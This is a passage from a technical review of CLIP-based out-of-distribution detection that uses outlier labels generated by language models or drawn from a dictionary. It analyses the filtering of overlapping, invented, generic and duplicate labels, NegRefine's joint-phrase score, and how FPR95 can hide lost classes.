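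Some of EOE's gain on SUN and Places could come from such cases, but most of its gain on iNaturalist can't, because EOE lowers FPR95 there by almost 19 points and only 2.5% of the sampled images showed an ID class.

### Matching names and measuring similarity

EOE's string matching, like the noun filter of Ming and colleagues, removes only exact copies of ID names. It removes "balloon" but keeps "Hot air balloon", and it doesn't match "sailing boat" to "sailboat".

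A looser rule could delete every label that contains an ID name. This would remove "Hot air balloon" and "Lush green valley", but not "Volcanic eruption". If "dog" were an ID name, the rule would also delete "hot dog" and "prairie dog", which are legitimate outlier labels.

Comparing meanings instead of spellings takes three steps:

1. A text encoder turns each ID name and each proposed label into a vector.
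2. For each label, the program finds the highest cosine similarity to any ID name.
3. If this similarity is above a cutoff, the program deletes the label.

Cao and colleagues used a text-similarity cutoff of 0.85 when ImageNet-20 was the ID set, because too many ID images would otherwise have counted as outliers. ImageNet-20 is prone to this problem because a language model asked for something that looks like an eft could easily answer "salamander", which also describes an eft. In CLIP, two short texts are usually far more similar to each other than a text is to an image, so 0.85 isn't comparable with the text-image similarities of around 0.3.

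The paper doesn't report results on ImageNet-20 without the cutoff, so the cutoff's benefit is unknown. Some labels probably still fit the ID images too well. With no penalty (β = 0), FPR95 rises from 14.07% with one label per class to 19.27% with ten, which is worse than MCM's 17.40%. The paper doesn't mention a cutoff for any other ID set, so a user with a new list of classes would have to decide whether it needs one.

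### Why a strict cutoff also removes useful labels

Text similarity measures how related two names are, but it doesn't show whether one includes the other. Suppose "horse" is an ID class and a language model proposes five labels with these invented similarities:

| Proposed label | Similarity to "horse" | Is it a horse? | Cutoff 0.90 | Cutoff 0.85 | Cutoff 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pony | 0.91 | yes | delete | delete | delete |
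| zebra | 0.87 | no | keep | delete | delete |
| thoroughbred | 0.83 | yes | keep | keep | delete |
| giraffe | 0.81 | no | keep | keep | delete |
| tractor | 0.70 | no | keep | keep | keep |

No cutoff removes both labels for kinds of horse and keeps "zebra". The strictest one leaves only "tractor", which will not help detect zebras. Near outliers have names close to an ID name, so a strict cutoff protects ID images but makes near outliers harder to detect.

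For dictionary labels, *NegRefine* measured this trade-off directly. NegLabel and CSP normally keep the 15% of WordNet words that are least similar to the ID names. Keeping a larger share admits closer words. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with ImageNet-1K as the ID set:

| Share of words kept | iNaturalist, NegLabel | iNaturalist, CSP | iNaturalist, NegRefine | NINCO, NegLabel | NINCO, CSP | NINCO, NegRefine |
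|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.85 | 1.54 | 1.47 | 68.70 | 68.65 | 61.96 |
| 50% | 4.71 | 3.35 | 3.47 | 67.81 | 66.54 | 60.21 |
| 100% | 8.53 | 5.85 | 6.20 | 68.59 | 65.28 | 61.77 |

The closer words steadily worsen detection of far outliers, as expected. They help with NINCO's near outliers by at most 3.4 points, but AUROC on NINCO falls for all three methods. A strict cutoff therefore does little harm here. It might do more with generated labels, because a language model can be asked specifically for look-alikes, while the closest dictionary words are a mix of look-alikes, synonyms and subtypes.

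### Asking a language model what to remove

Ansari, Wang and Xiong, who developed *NegRefine* in 2025, start with CSP's roughly 8,500 labels and have a language model check them one by one:

1. The model receives the question of whether the label is a proper noun, like the name of an entity. If it answers yes, the program deletes the label.
2. Otherwise, CLIP's text encoder finds the ten ID names most similar to the label.
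3. For each of the ten, the model receives the question of whether the label is a subcategory of that name. One yes is enough to delete the label.

About 6,750 labels pass the first check, so limiting the third step to ten names per label reduces the number of subcategory questions from 6.75 million to at most 67,500. These questions are all asked before testing, and a fairly small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, can answer them. Three other open models gave almost the same results, with average FPR95 between 30.04% and 30.26%.

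The team found WordNet's hierarchy of terms unreliable for this purpose. For example, it puts "African daisy" on the same level as "daisy".

The first check removes 1,749 proper nouns, including "Tobago" and "Budapest". The team argues that this loses little, because a more general label such as "island" will catch an outlier image of Tobago. The subcategory check removes 307 labels, including "tandoor" (a stove) and "morchella" (a mushroom). With the rest of NegRefine in place, removing the proper nouns lowers average FPR95 by 0.61 points and removing the subcategories lowers it by 0.88 points, which is about eight times as much per deleted label.

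The language model can also remove useful labels. It removed "calendula" as a kind of daisy, but calendulas are marigolds in the daisy family, so the label was useful for a detector that has to tell daisies from similar flowers.

### What the filter would do for generated labels

The subcategory question should work for generated labels too, and it would probably remove "Hot air balloon" and "Tropical coral reef" from EOE's list. At ten questions per label, 500 labels need at most 5,000 questions.

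But it covers only one of the four kinds of overlap. Coffee isn't a subcategory of espresso, so "coffee" would stay, as would "dog" when the ID classes are breeds. These broader terms matter less for NegLabel and CSP, whose selection rule already favours words far from the ID names. The results in the last table may partly reflect this gap. NegRefine's average FPR95 is 4.35 points lower than CSP's with 15% of the dictionary, but only 1.33 points lower with the whole dictionary, which must contain far more overlapping words.

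It might be better to ask whether a generated label could correctly describe a photo of the ID class. This question would catch synonyms and broader terms, and most narrower terms if it were worded to ask about "some photos". None of the experiments here tests this.

The proper noun check looks less useful for EOE, whose printed list for ImageNet-1K contains few proper nouns apart from the Milky Way. The check could be harmful when the ID classes are car models, because the sensible outlier labels are then other car models, and a language model might well call all of them proper nouns. *NegRefine* uses cars as an ID set, but only with far outliers such as plants and scenes.

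### Pictures with several objects

No filter can solve the problem of a picture that shows both a bee and a flower, so NegRefine also changes the score. CLIP learned from captions, which often mention several things at once, so the phrase "bee and tickseed sunflower" should fit such a picture better than "tickseed sunflower" alone. If the picture has no bee, adding "bee" shouldn't improve the fit much.

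For each image, the method takes the five best ID names and the five best outlier labels, and joins them into 25 phrases. It then calculates

M = max exp(s(joint)/τ) / (exp(s(joint)/τ) + exp(s(outlier)/τ))

where s(joint) is the similarity of a joint phrase, s(outlier) is that of the outlier label in it, τ is 0.01, and the maximum runs over all 25 phrases. The final score is the summed score plus 2 × M.

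The bee photo has a similarity of 0.344 to the joint phrase and 0.319 to the flower alone, which gives a value of 0.92. The method can also help with a single object that fits two labels. A leaf-shaped necklace has a similarity of 0.291 to "pinnate-leaved item" and 0.340 to the joint phrase, which gives a value of 0.99. For one outlier from NINCO, the joint phrase adds only 0.016 to the similarity, which gives a value of 0.83.

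The new score can rescue very few ID images, despite what these examples suggest. M can't exceed 1, and the new threshold is 2.85, so an image still needs a summed score of at least 0.85. The old threshold was 0.91, so only ID images with summed scores between 0.85 and 0.91 can benefit. Calculated from the two best labels on each side, the summed score is about 0.14 for the bee and 0.32 for the necklace, so both would still fail unless the filter also removed the competing labels.

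Most of the benefit must therefore come from rejecting more outliers. An outlier with a summed score of 0.95 used to pass easily. It now also needs an M of 0.95, so adding an ID name has to raise the similarity by about 0.03.

The ablation is consistent with this interpretation, since the joint phrases help most on NINCO. The table shows FPR95 in percent. "Clean" is the set of 2,715 images left after manually cleaning older test sets.

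| Version | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Clean | NINCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 1.54 | 28.94 | 38.75 | 68.65 | 34.47 |
| With the filter | 1.28 | 24.93 | 35.37 | 65.93 | 31.88 |
| With joint phrases | 1.74 | 26.23 | 35.26 | 63.57 | 31.70 |
| With both | 1.47 | 23.85 | 33.18 | 61.96 | 30.12 |

When the joint score uses only the best ID name and outlier label, average FPR95 is 36.86%, which is worse than using the filter alone. Averaging over the 25 phrases instead of taking the best one gives 38.89%. The weight of M has much less effect, with results between 30.12% and 30.61% for weights from 1 to 4.

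Another approach compares the labels with small patches of the image, so that the bee and the flower can each match their own patch. GL-MCM, which adds patches to MCM and uses no outlier labels, lowers average FPR95 on these four sets from 52.59% to 44.46%. *NegRefine* tested patches in place of joint phrases and reports a lower AUROC at every weight tried.

Joint phrases need only two lists of labels, so they could also work with generated labels. But combining joint phrases with EOE would take some rescaling, because EOE's scores on ImageNet-1K are below one thousandth and a term between 0 and 1 would far outweigh them.

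### How FPR95 hides the damage

If overlapping labels push some ID images below the threshold, most of the harm does not show up in FPR95, because the metric uses a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The harm shows up only as additional outliers accepted when that threshold is lowered.

Suppose the ID set is ImageNet-1K, with 50 test images per class, and the detector accepts 47,500 images and rejects 2,500. Overlapping labels then push all 250 images of coral reefs, valleys, volcanoes, balloons and beaches to the bottom of the ranking. If the detector had accepted all of them before, the threshold must fall to admit 250 images from other classes and keep the total at 47,500. If 80 of 10,000 outliers score between the old and new thresholds, FPR95 rises by 0.8 points. AUROC falls by half a point at most. These changes are small even though the classifier can no longer recognize five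 of its classes.

The loss of even one class is much more visible with a short list such as ImageNet-10.

Ordinary classification accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because the predicted class is the best-matching ID name, and adding outlier labels doesn't change that match. However, the share of ID images that the detector both accepts and names correctly can fall.

For example, suppose CLIP classifies 700 of 1,000 ID images correctly, and the detector rejects 50 images, 20 of which CLIP had classified correctly. That leaves 680 images that are both accepted and correctly classified. Now suppose overlapping labels cause the detector to reject 30 clear pictures of daisies, all correctly classified. To keep accepting 95% of ID images, the detector needs a lower threshold, which admits 30 of the images it used to reject, 12 of them correctly classified. The total drops to 662. It drops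 because the images with the lowest MCM scores tend to be ambiguous, and CLIP often misclassifies those, whereas an overlapping label can remove images that CLIP classifies correctly.

Reporting the share of accepted images for each ID class would expose such losses. Neither Cao and colleagues nor the *NegRefine* team reports it.

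## Invented, generic and repeated labels

A proposed label can be faulty even if it doesn't describe an ID class. It may name something that doesn't exist or isn't in the picture, be so general that it fits every picture, or repeat a label already on the list. The detector uses only similarities, so whether a label is true matters less than how closely CLIP matches it to ID images.

### Names for things that aren't there

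Suppose a photo of an empty dining table has a similarity of 0.27 to the ID class name "dining table". The table lists the photo's summed score at a temperature of 0.01 when a single outlier label competes with that name. The similarities are invented.

| Outlier label | Similarity | ID score |
|---|---|---|
| a meaningless string | 0.15 | 0.99999 |
| "umbrella", absent and unlikely | 0.18 | 0.9999 |
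| "plate", absent but common on tables | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| "pizza", absent but a close match | 0.28 | 0.27 |

A label that matches no picture is almost harmless. Even 2,500 meaningless strings, each with a similarity of 0.15 to the image, would lower the score only to 0.985. Labels for objects absent from the image do harm when those objects often appear alongside the ID class. For example, captions of dining tables frequently mention plates and food, so CLIP may give an image of an empty table a fairly high similarity to those words.

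Comparing labels with the image should filter out many of a captioner's mistakes, since the label for an absent object usually matches poorly. In ZOC, though, the decoder and this check both use the output of the same CLIP image encoder, so they can share the same errors. If that output resembles the output for a pizza, the decoder may output "pizza" and CLIP may then match the word to the image as well. Esmaeilpour and colleagues don't report how often their decoder produces labels for absent objects.

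A language model can also invent a species name. CLIP's text encoder produces a vector for any text, and the vector for a made-up name such as "crested marsh warbler" is probably close to those of warbler photos. The name would then act much like that of a real sibling species, helping to reject photos of unlisted warblers but sometimes lowering the probability of listed ones.

One of the labels that GPT-3.5 proposed for EOE's food test is "Lychee chicken tacos", which is not an established dish. Tacos are one of the outlier classes in that test, so this label may be more useful than the name of a real but unrelated food. Cao and colleagues don't count how many of their labels name things that don't exist, and such a count would be little help in judging how well the labels work for detection.

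### Random strings are not always inert

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested meaningless labels. They ran each of ImageNet-1K's 50,000 validation images twice, first with all 1,000 class names and then without the name of the image's own class, which made the image an outlier. This is a hard test because the list still contains the classes most similar to the missing one.

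They then added either random strings of two to eight characters, such as "braxl", or random vectors with the same mean and spread as the class-name vectors. The detector rejects an image if one of these additions matches it best (the hard rule from the comparison of scores). Without additions, it must accept all 50,000 outliers.

The table shows results for four of the six classifiers tested. CoCa, LanguageBind and SigLIP are the same general type of model as CLIP.

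| Model | Added labels | Outliers accepted | ID images named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 50,000 | 31,023 |
| CLIP | 2,500 random strings | 35,092 | 28,657 |
| CLIP | 2,500 random vectors | 40,497 | 29,291 |
| CoCa | none | 50,000 | 31,725 |
| CoCa | 2,500 random strings | 34,360 | 29,107 |
| CoCa | 2,500 random vectors | 49,866 | 31,719 |
| LanguageBind | none | 50,000 | 39,243 |
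| LanguageBind | 2,500 random strings | 21,230 | 34,540 |
| LanguageBind | 2,500 random vectors | 49,032 | 39,210 |
| SigLIP | none | 50,000 | 37,851 |
| SigLIP | 2,500 random strings | 26,110 | 34,507 |
| SigLIP | 2,500 random vectors | 2,258 | 10,561 |

The random vectors are harmless as labels in CoCa, where all 2,500 together override six correct answers and catch 134 outliers. In SigLIP, vectors made the same way override 72% of the correct answers, so whether a label is harmless can depend on the model.

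Random strings have a clear effect in all six models. With CLIP, they reject 30% of the outliers and lose 7.6% of the correct answers. A meaningless string can still end up near some images, and among 2,500 strings a few will fit many images. Miller and colleagues single out "awy", which was unusually effective at catching outliers in ImageBind.

The strings help less than these counts suggest. With a threshold that keeps 95% of CLIP's correct answers, 46.2% of the accepted predictions are correct without the strings and 49.8% with them. In some models, the strings mostly catch low-confidence outliers that a threshold would have rejected anyway. The 95% also seems to refer only to the correct answers that remain after the strings have displaced some, which would inflate the 49.8%.

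Adding real names instead of strings reduced both accuracy and outlier detection. The team added increasing numbers of WordNet nouns that share a grandparent, but not a parent, with an ImageNet class in the hierarchy. The experiment seems to treat these names as further classes to recognize, not as reasons to reject an image, so it is a good argument against listing every noun as a class but a poor test of outlier labels. A detector using the hard rule would also lose accuracy, because the loss comes from images that match an added name better than their own.

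### Invented details about known classes

The best measurements of invented text come from work in which a language model describes the ID classes rather than generating outlier labels. Dai and colleagues asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for visual features of each class and compared images with phrases such as "hen which has yellow beak". Two of the features it gave for "hen", a featherless head and webbed legs, were wrong.

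The table shows the results of using all the descriptions without checking them. FPR95 is averaged over the four usual far-OOD datasets, and all figures are percentages.

| ID set | Accuracy, names | Accuracy, descriptions | FPR95, names | FPR95, descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 64.05 | 68.03 | 42.74 | 48.99 |
| Birds | 56.35 | 57.75 | 7.09 | 4.72 |
| Cars | 61.56 | 63.26 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
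| Food | 85.61 | 88.50 | 1.86 | 3.86 |
| Pets | 81.88 | 86.92 | 1.70 | 3.52 |

The descriptions improve classification on all five ID sets but worsen outlier detection on four. Dai and colleagues attribute the harm to hallucination, meaning details the language model made up. They support this by showing that descriptions raise the similarity between outliers and their best-matching ID class.

Correct descriptions could also make outliers look like known classes. The features for "goldfish" include "a small mouth" and "dorsal fins", which fit countless other fish. Such features can still help to tell a goldfish from the other 999 classes, most of which aren't fish, but they can also make an unlisted fish look more like a goldfish. That would explain why accuracy and outlier detection move in opposite directions, although only the harm has been measured, not its cause.

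Their remedy tests whether the language model gives equivalent answers when asked again:

1. The language model writes several sets of features for each class, with some randomness in its sampling.
2. For each set, the program retrieves the 50 best-matching images from a pool of 50,000 unlabelled ImageNet photos.
3. Two sets count as consistent if the cosine similarity between their retrieval results is above 0.9. With 50 images each, this means that they share at least 46.
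4. The confidence for a class is the share of its sets that fall into the largest consistent group.
5. If the confidence is at least 0.5, the detector uses the features. Otherwise, it uses the class name alone.

Because the method compares retrieved images instead of wording, two differently phrased lists can still match. The full method also runs an object detector with 600 categories on each test image and compares the names of the detected objects with the features.

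On ImageNet-1K, the full method has an average FPR95 of 37.71%. Without the consistency check, it rises to 47.87%, which is worse than the 42.13% from using class names alone. So the descriptions help only when they are filtered. Most of the check's benefit comes from iNaturalist, where it lowers FPR95 from 48.30% to 22.88%. On the other three sets, it lowers FPR95 by between 3 and 7 points.

The check's success doesn't establish the cause, because vague features may also retrieve different images each time and fail the check. The check also can't catch a mistake that the language model repeats consistently. If the model listed a featherless head as a feature of hens in every answer, the retrieved images could agree perfectly.

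The photos in the pool come from ImageNet's training set, so they show the ID classes. The method doesn't need labels for them, but a user who has only class names couldn't run it in this form.

For outlier labels, this kind of check would have to test whether the retrieved photos show a listed class. As it stands, an invented bird name passes easily if it consistently retrieves the same 50 photos, but the label should be removed if those photos show a listed species.

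### Words that fit every picture

A label such as "object" or "thing" is true of almost any photograph. CLIP has no "none of these" option, and the effect of adding such a label to provide one depends on the detection score.

Suppose "object" is the only outlier label and has a similarity of 0.22 to every image. With the summed score at a temperature of 0.01, an image whose best ID similarity is 0.28 scores 0.998, and one at 0.19 scores 0.05. The label acts as a soft threshold on raw similarity, centred at 0.22. It rejects outliers that match no ID label well, but a wolf that matches "dog" at 0.27 scores 0.99, and a murky photo of a real dog at 0.21 scores only 0.27.

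Raw similarity is often a poor way to detect outliers. In the test with each image's own class removed, Miller and colleagues report an AUROC of 72.2% for CLIP's raw similarity and 79.7% for its softmax. The softmax also has the higher AUROC in the other four models where they compare the two. Earlier results with MaxLogit, which thresholds raw similarity, suggest that the ID list matters. MaxLogit does much worse than MCM on far outliers with ImageNet-1K but much better with a list of birds, so a generic label would probably help most with short, narrow lists.

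The label "object" would affect EOE's score less. The score subtracts a quarter of the highest outlier similarity, so "object" matters only for images where no other outlier label reaches 0.22. Raising that maximum from 0.20 to 0.22 lowers an image's score by 0.005 in the linear approximation.

Miller and colleagues didn't try "object" or "thing" as labels on their classifiers. Their closest test used ViLD, an object detector that finds and names several things in each picture and already has "background" as a label for everything else. On 4,952 pictures, it made 1,485,600 detections of classes that weren't on its list, or exactly 300 per picture, which looks like an upper limit on its output. The generic label evidently did little to reduce the errors.

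Adding 100 random strings cut ViLD's errors by more than a quarter. But with a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct detections, only 2.7% of accepted detections were correct, down from 7.5%. The number of errors can therefore drop sharply even when the remaining detections are ranked worse.

### Does a common word leave the ranking alone?

As an earlier example showed, a function word such as "the" can change the ranking of images even if it appears in every ZOC caption, contrary to what Esmaeilpour and colleagues claim. The reason is easier to see in general form. If I is the sum of the exponentials for the ID labels, O the sum for the other outlier labels and c the contribution of the common word, the summed score ranks images by

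(O + c) / I

with the lowest ratio counting as the most ID-like. The term c / I is larger for images that match the ID names weakly, so a common word always counts against them. As c grows, O matters less and the ranking approaches one by I alone, just as with "object". The claim holds if I is the same for every image or if c is negligible.

At a low temperature, a function word such as "the" barely changes the score of a clear picture. Suppose "the" has a similarity of 0.18 to the image. An in-distribution image with a similarity of 0.28 to its own name and 0.24 to the best outlier label scores 0.98 with or without "the". If those two similarities are only 0.20 and 0.19, adding "the" lowers the score from 0.73 to 0.67. Function words may therefore help detection slightly if most images with such low, close similarities are outliers.

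Esmaeilpour and colleagues don't test the claim. Doing so would take a single extra run with a standard list of function words removed.

### Repeats in EOE's list

In EOE's printed list for ImageNet-1K, "Colorful hot air balloons" and "Lush green meadow" each appear five times. A program can easily delete the copies, but for this list Cao and colleagues describe deleting only names that match an ID class.

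The effect of copies depends on whether the score sums over the labels or takes the best one. In a summed score, n copies of a label have the same effect as one copy whose similarity is higher by τ × ln n. At a temperature of 0.01, five copies add 0.016, which is a lot on CLIP's scale. For example, if a photo from the ID class "balloon" has a similarity of 0.30 to its own name and 0.29 to the outlier label "Colorful hot air balloons", the photo's summed score is 0.73 with one copy of the outlier label and 0.35 with five.

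The difference of maxima is 0.01 in both cases, because a copy has the same similarity as the original. EOE's penalty also uses a maximum, so repeats affect EOE's score only by shifting the average similarity in the denominator. For a landscape photo with an average similarity of 0.16 to the 1,000 ID names and 0.20 to the outlier labels, using all 296 labels instead of the 172 distinct ones lowers the score by about 0.0025 in the linear approximation. The repeats slightly increase the weight of scenery and are otherwise unimportant.

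For EOE, the larger problem with repetition is that it leaves fewer distinct labels. A user who asks for 300 names and gets 172 has 128 fewer labels that could match an outlier.

Deleting exact copies also leaves near copies behind. The Milky Way has five distinct labels on the list, including "Milky Way galaxy" and "Milky Way galaxy view". If they all match a night sky equally well, they affect a summed score as much as five copies of one label would. ZOC has the same weakness, because its union of words removes a second "dog" but not "dogs".

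Neither paper measures the effect of duplicates. The arithmetic for exact copies is certain, but only a rerun with the copies removed would show how often they change a decision.

### When the request itself fails

The repeats may come from how the program collected the list. Five of the printed entries are two labels run together with a bullet-point hyphen still between them, such as "Desert oasis with camels- Lavender field". These entries occur every 49 or 50 labels, which suggests that the program joined six shorter answers, the last three of them identical. With sampling randomness set to zero, a repeated request can easily return the same answer.

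A fused label probably does little harm, since few pictures match both halves. Its main drawback is that it replaces two usable labels with one poor one. A stray introductory sentence on the list would have a similar effect.

Some requests produce no usable list, as happened with Claude 2 and Llama 2 7B. Cao and colleagues left both out of their larger comparison, so its consistent results apply only to models that could complete the task and don't show how often a new model would fail. For a fixed list, a failed request is mostly an inconvenience because the user can try again before any images arrive. When a method queries the model about every image, the user can't retry in advance, and Reflexive Guidance left about one image in five without a score when it used GPT-4o.

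Cao and colleagues propose asking the language model whether it knows the ID classes and returning to MCM if it doesn't. An experiment by Dai and colleagues gives this some indirect support. When they had the language model estimate whether its own class descriptions were correct and filtered the descriptions by those estimates, average FPR95 was 40.83%, compared with 47.87% with no filter and 37.71% with their retrieval check. Self-assessment therefore achieved about 70% of the retrieval check's reduction in FPR95, although judging a description isn't the same as reporting that a name is unfamiliar.

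The question also tests only the language model, not CLIP. In the camera-trap test where EOE did much worse than MCM, a language model would probably have recognized most of the animals' names. CLIP couldn't match the pictures to those names, which no question to the language model would have revealed.

Returning to MCM requires a new threshold, as does any change to the list. MCM's scores are so much higher than EOE's that a program still using EOE's threshold would accept every image.

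Even a complete, well-formed list of labels can perform poorly by chance. With as much variation as Rozumnyi and colleagues found on NINCO, the best and worst of three lists would typically differ by about 19 points of FPR95, and a user normally has just one list. Setting the randomness to zero should reduce this variation, but it also removes useful disagreement between answers. Dai and colleagues deliberately keep some randomness because this disagreement indicates which answers not to trust.
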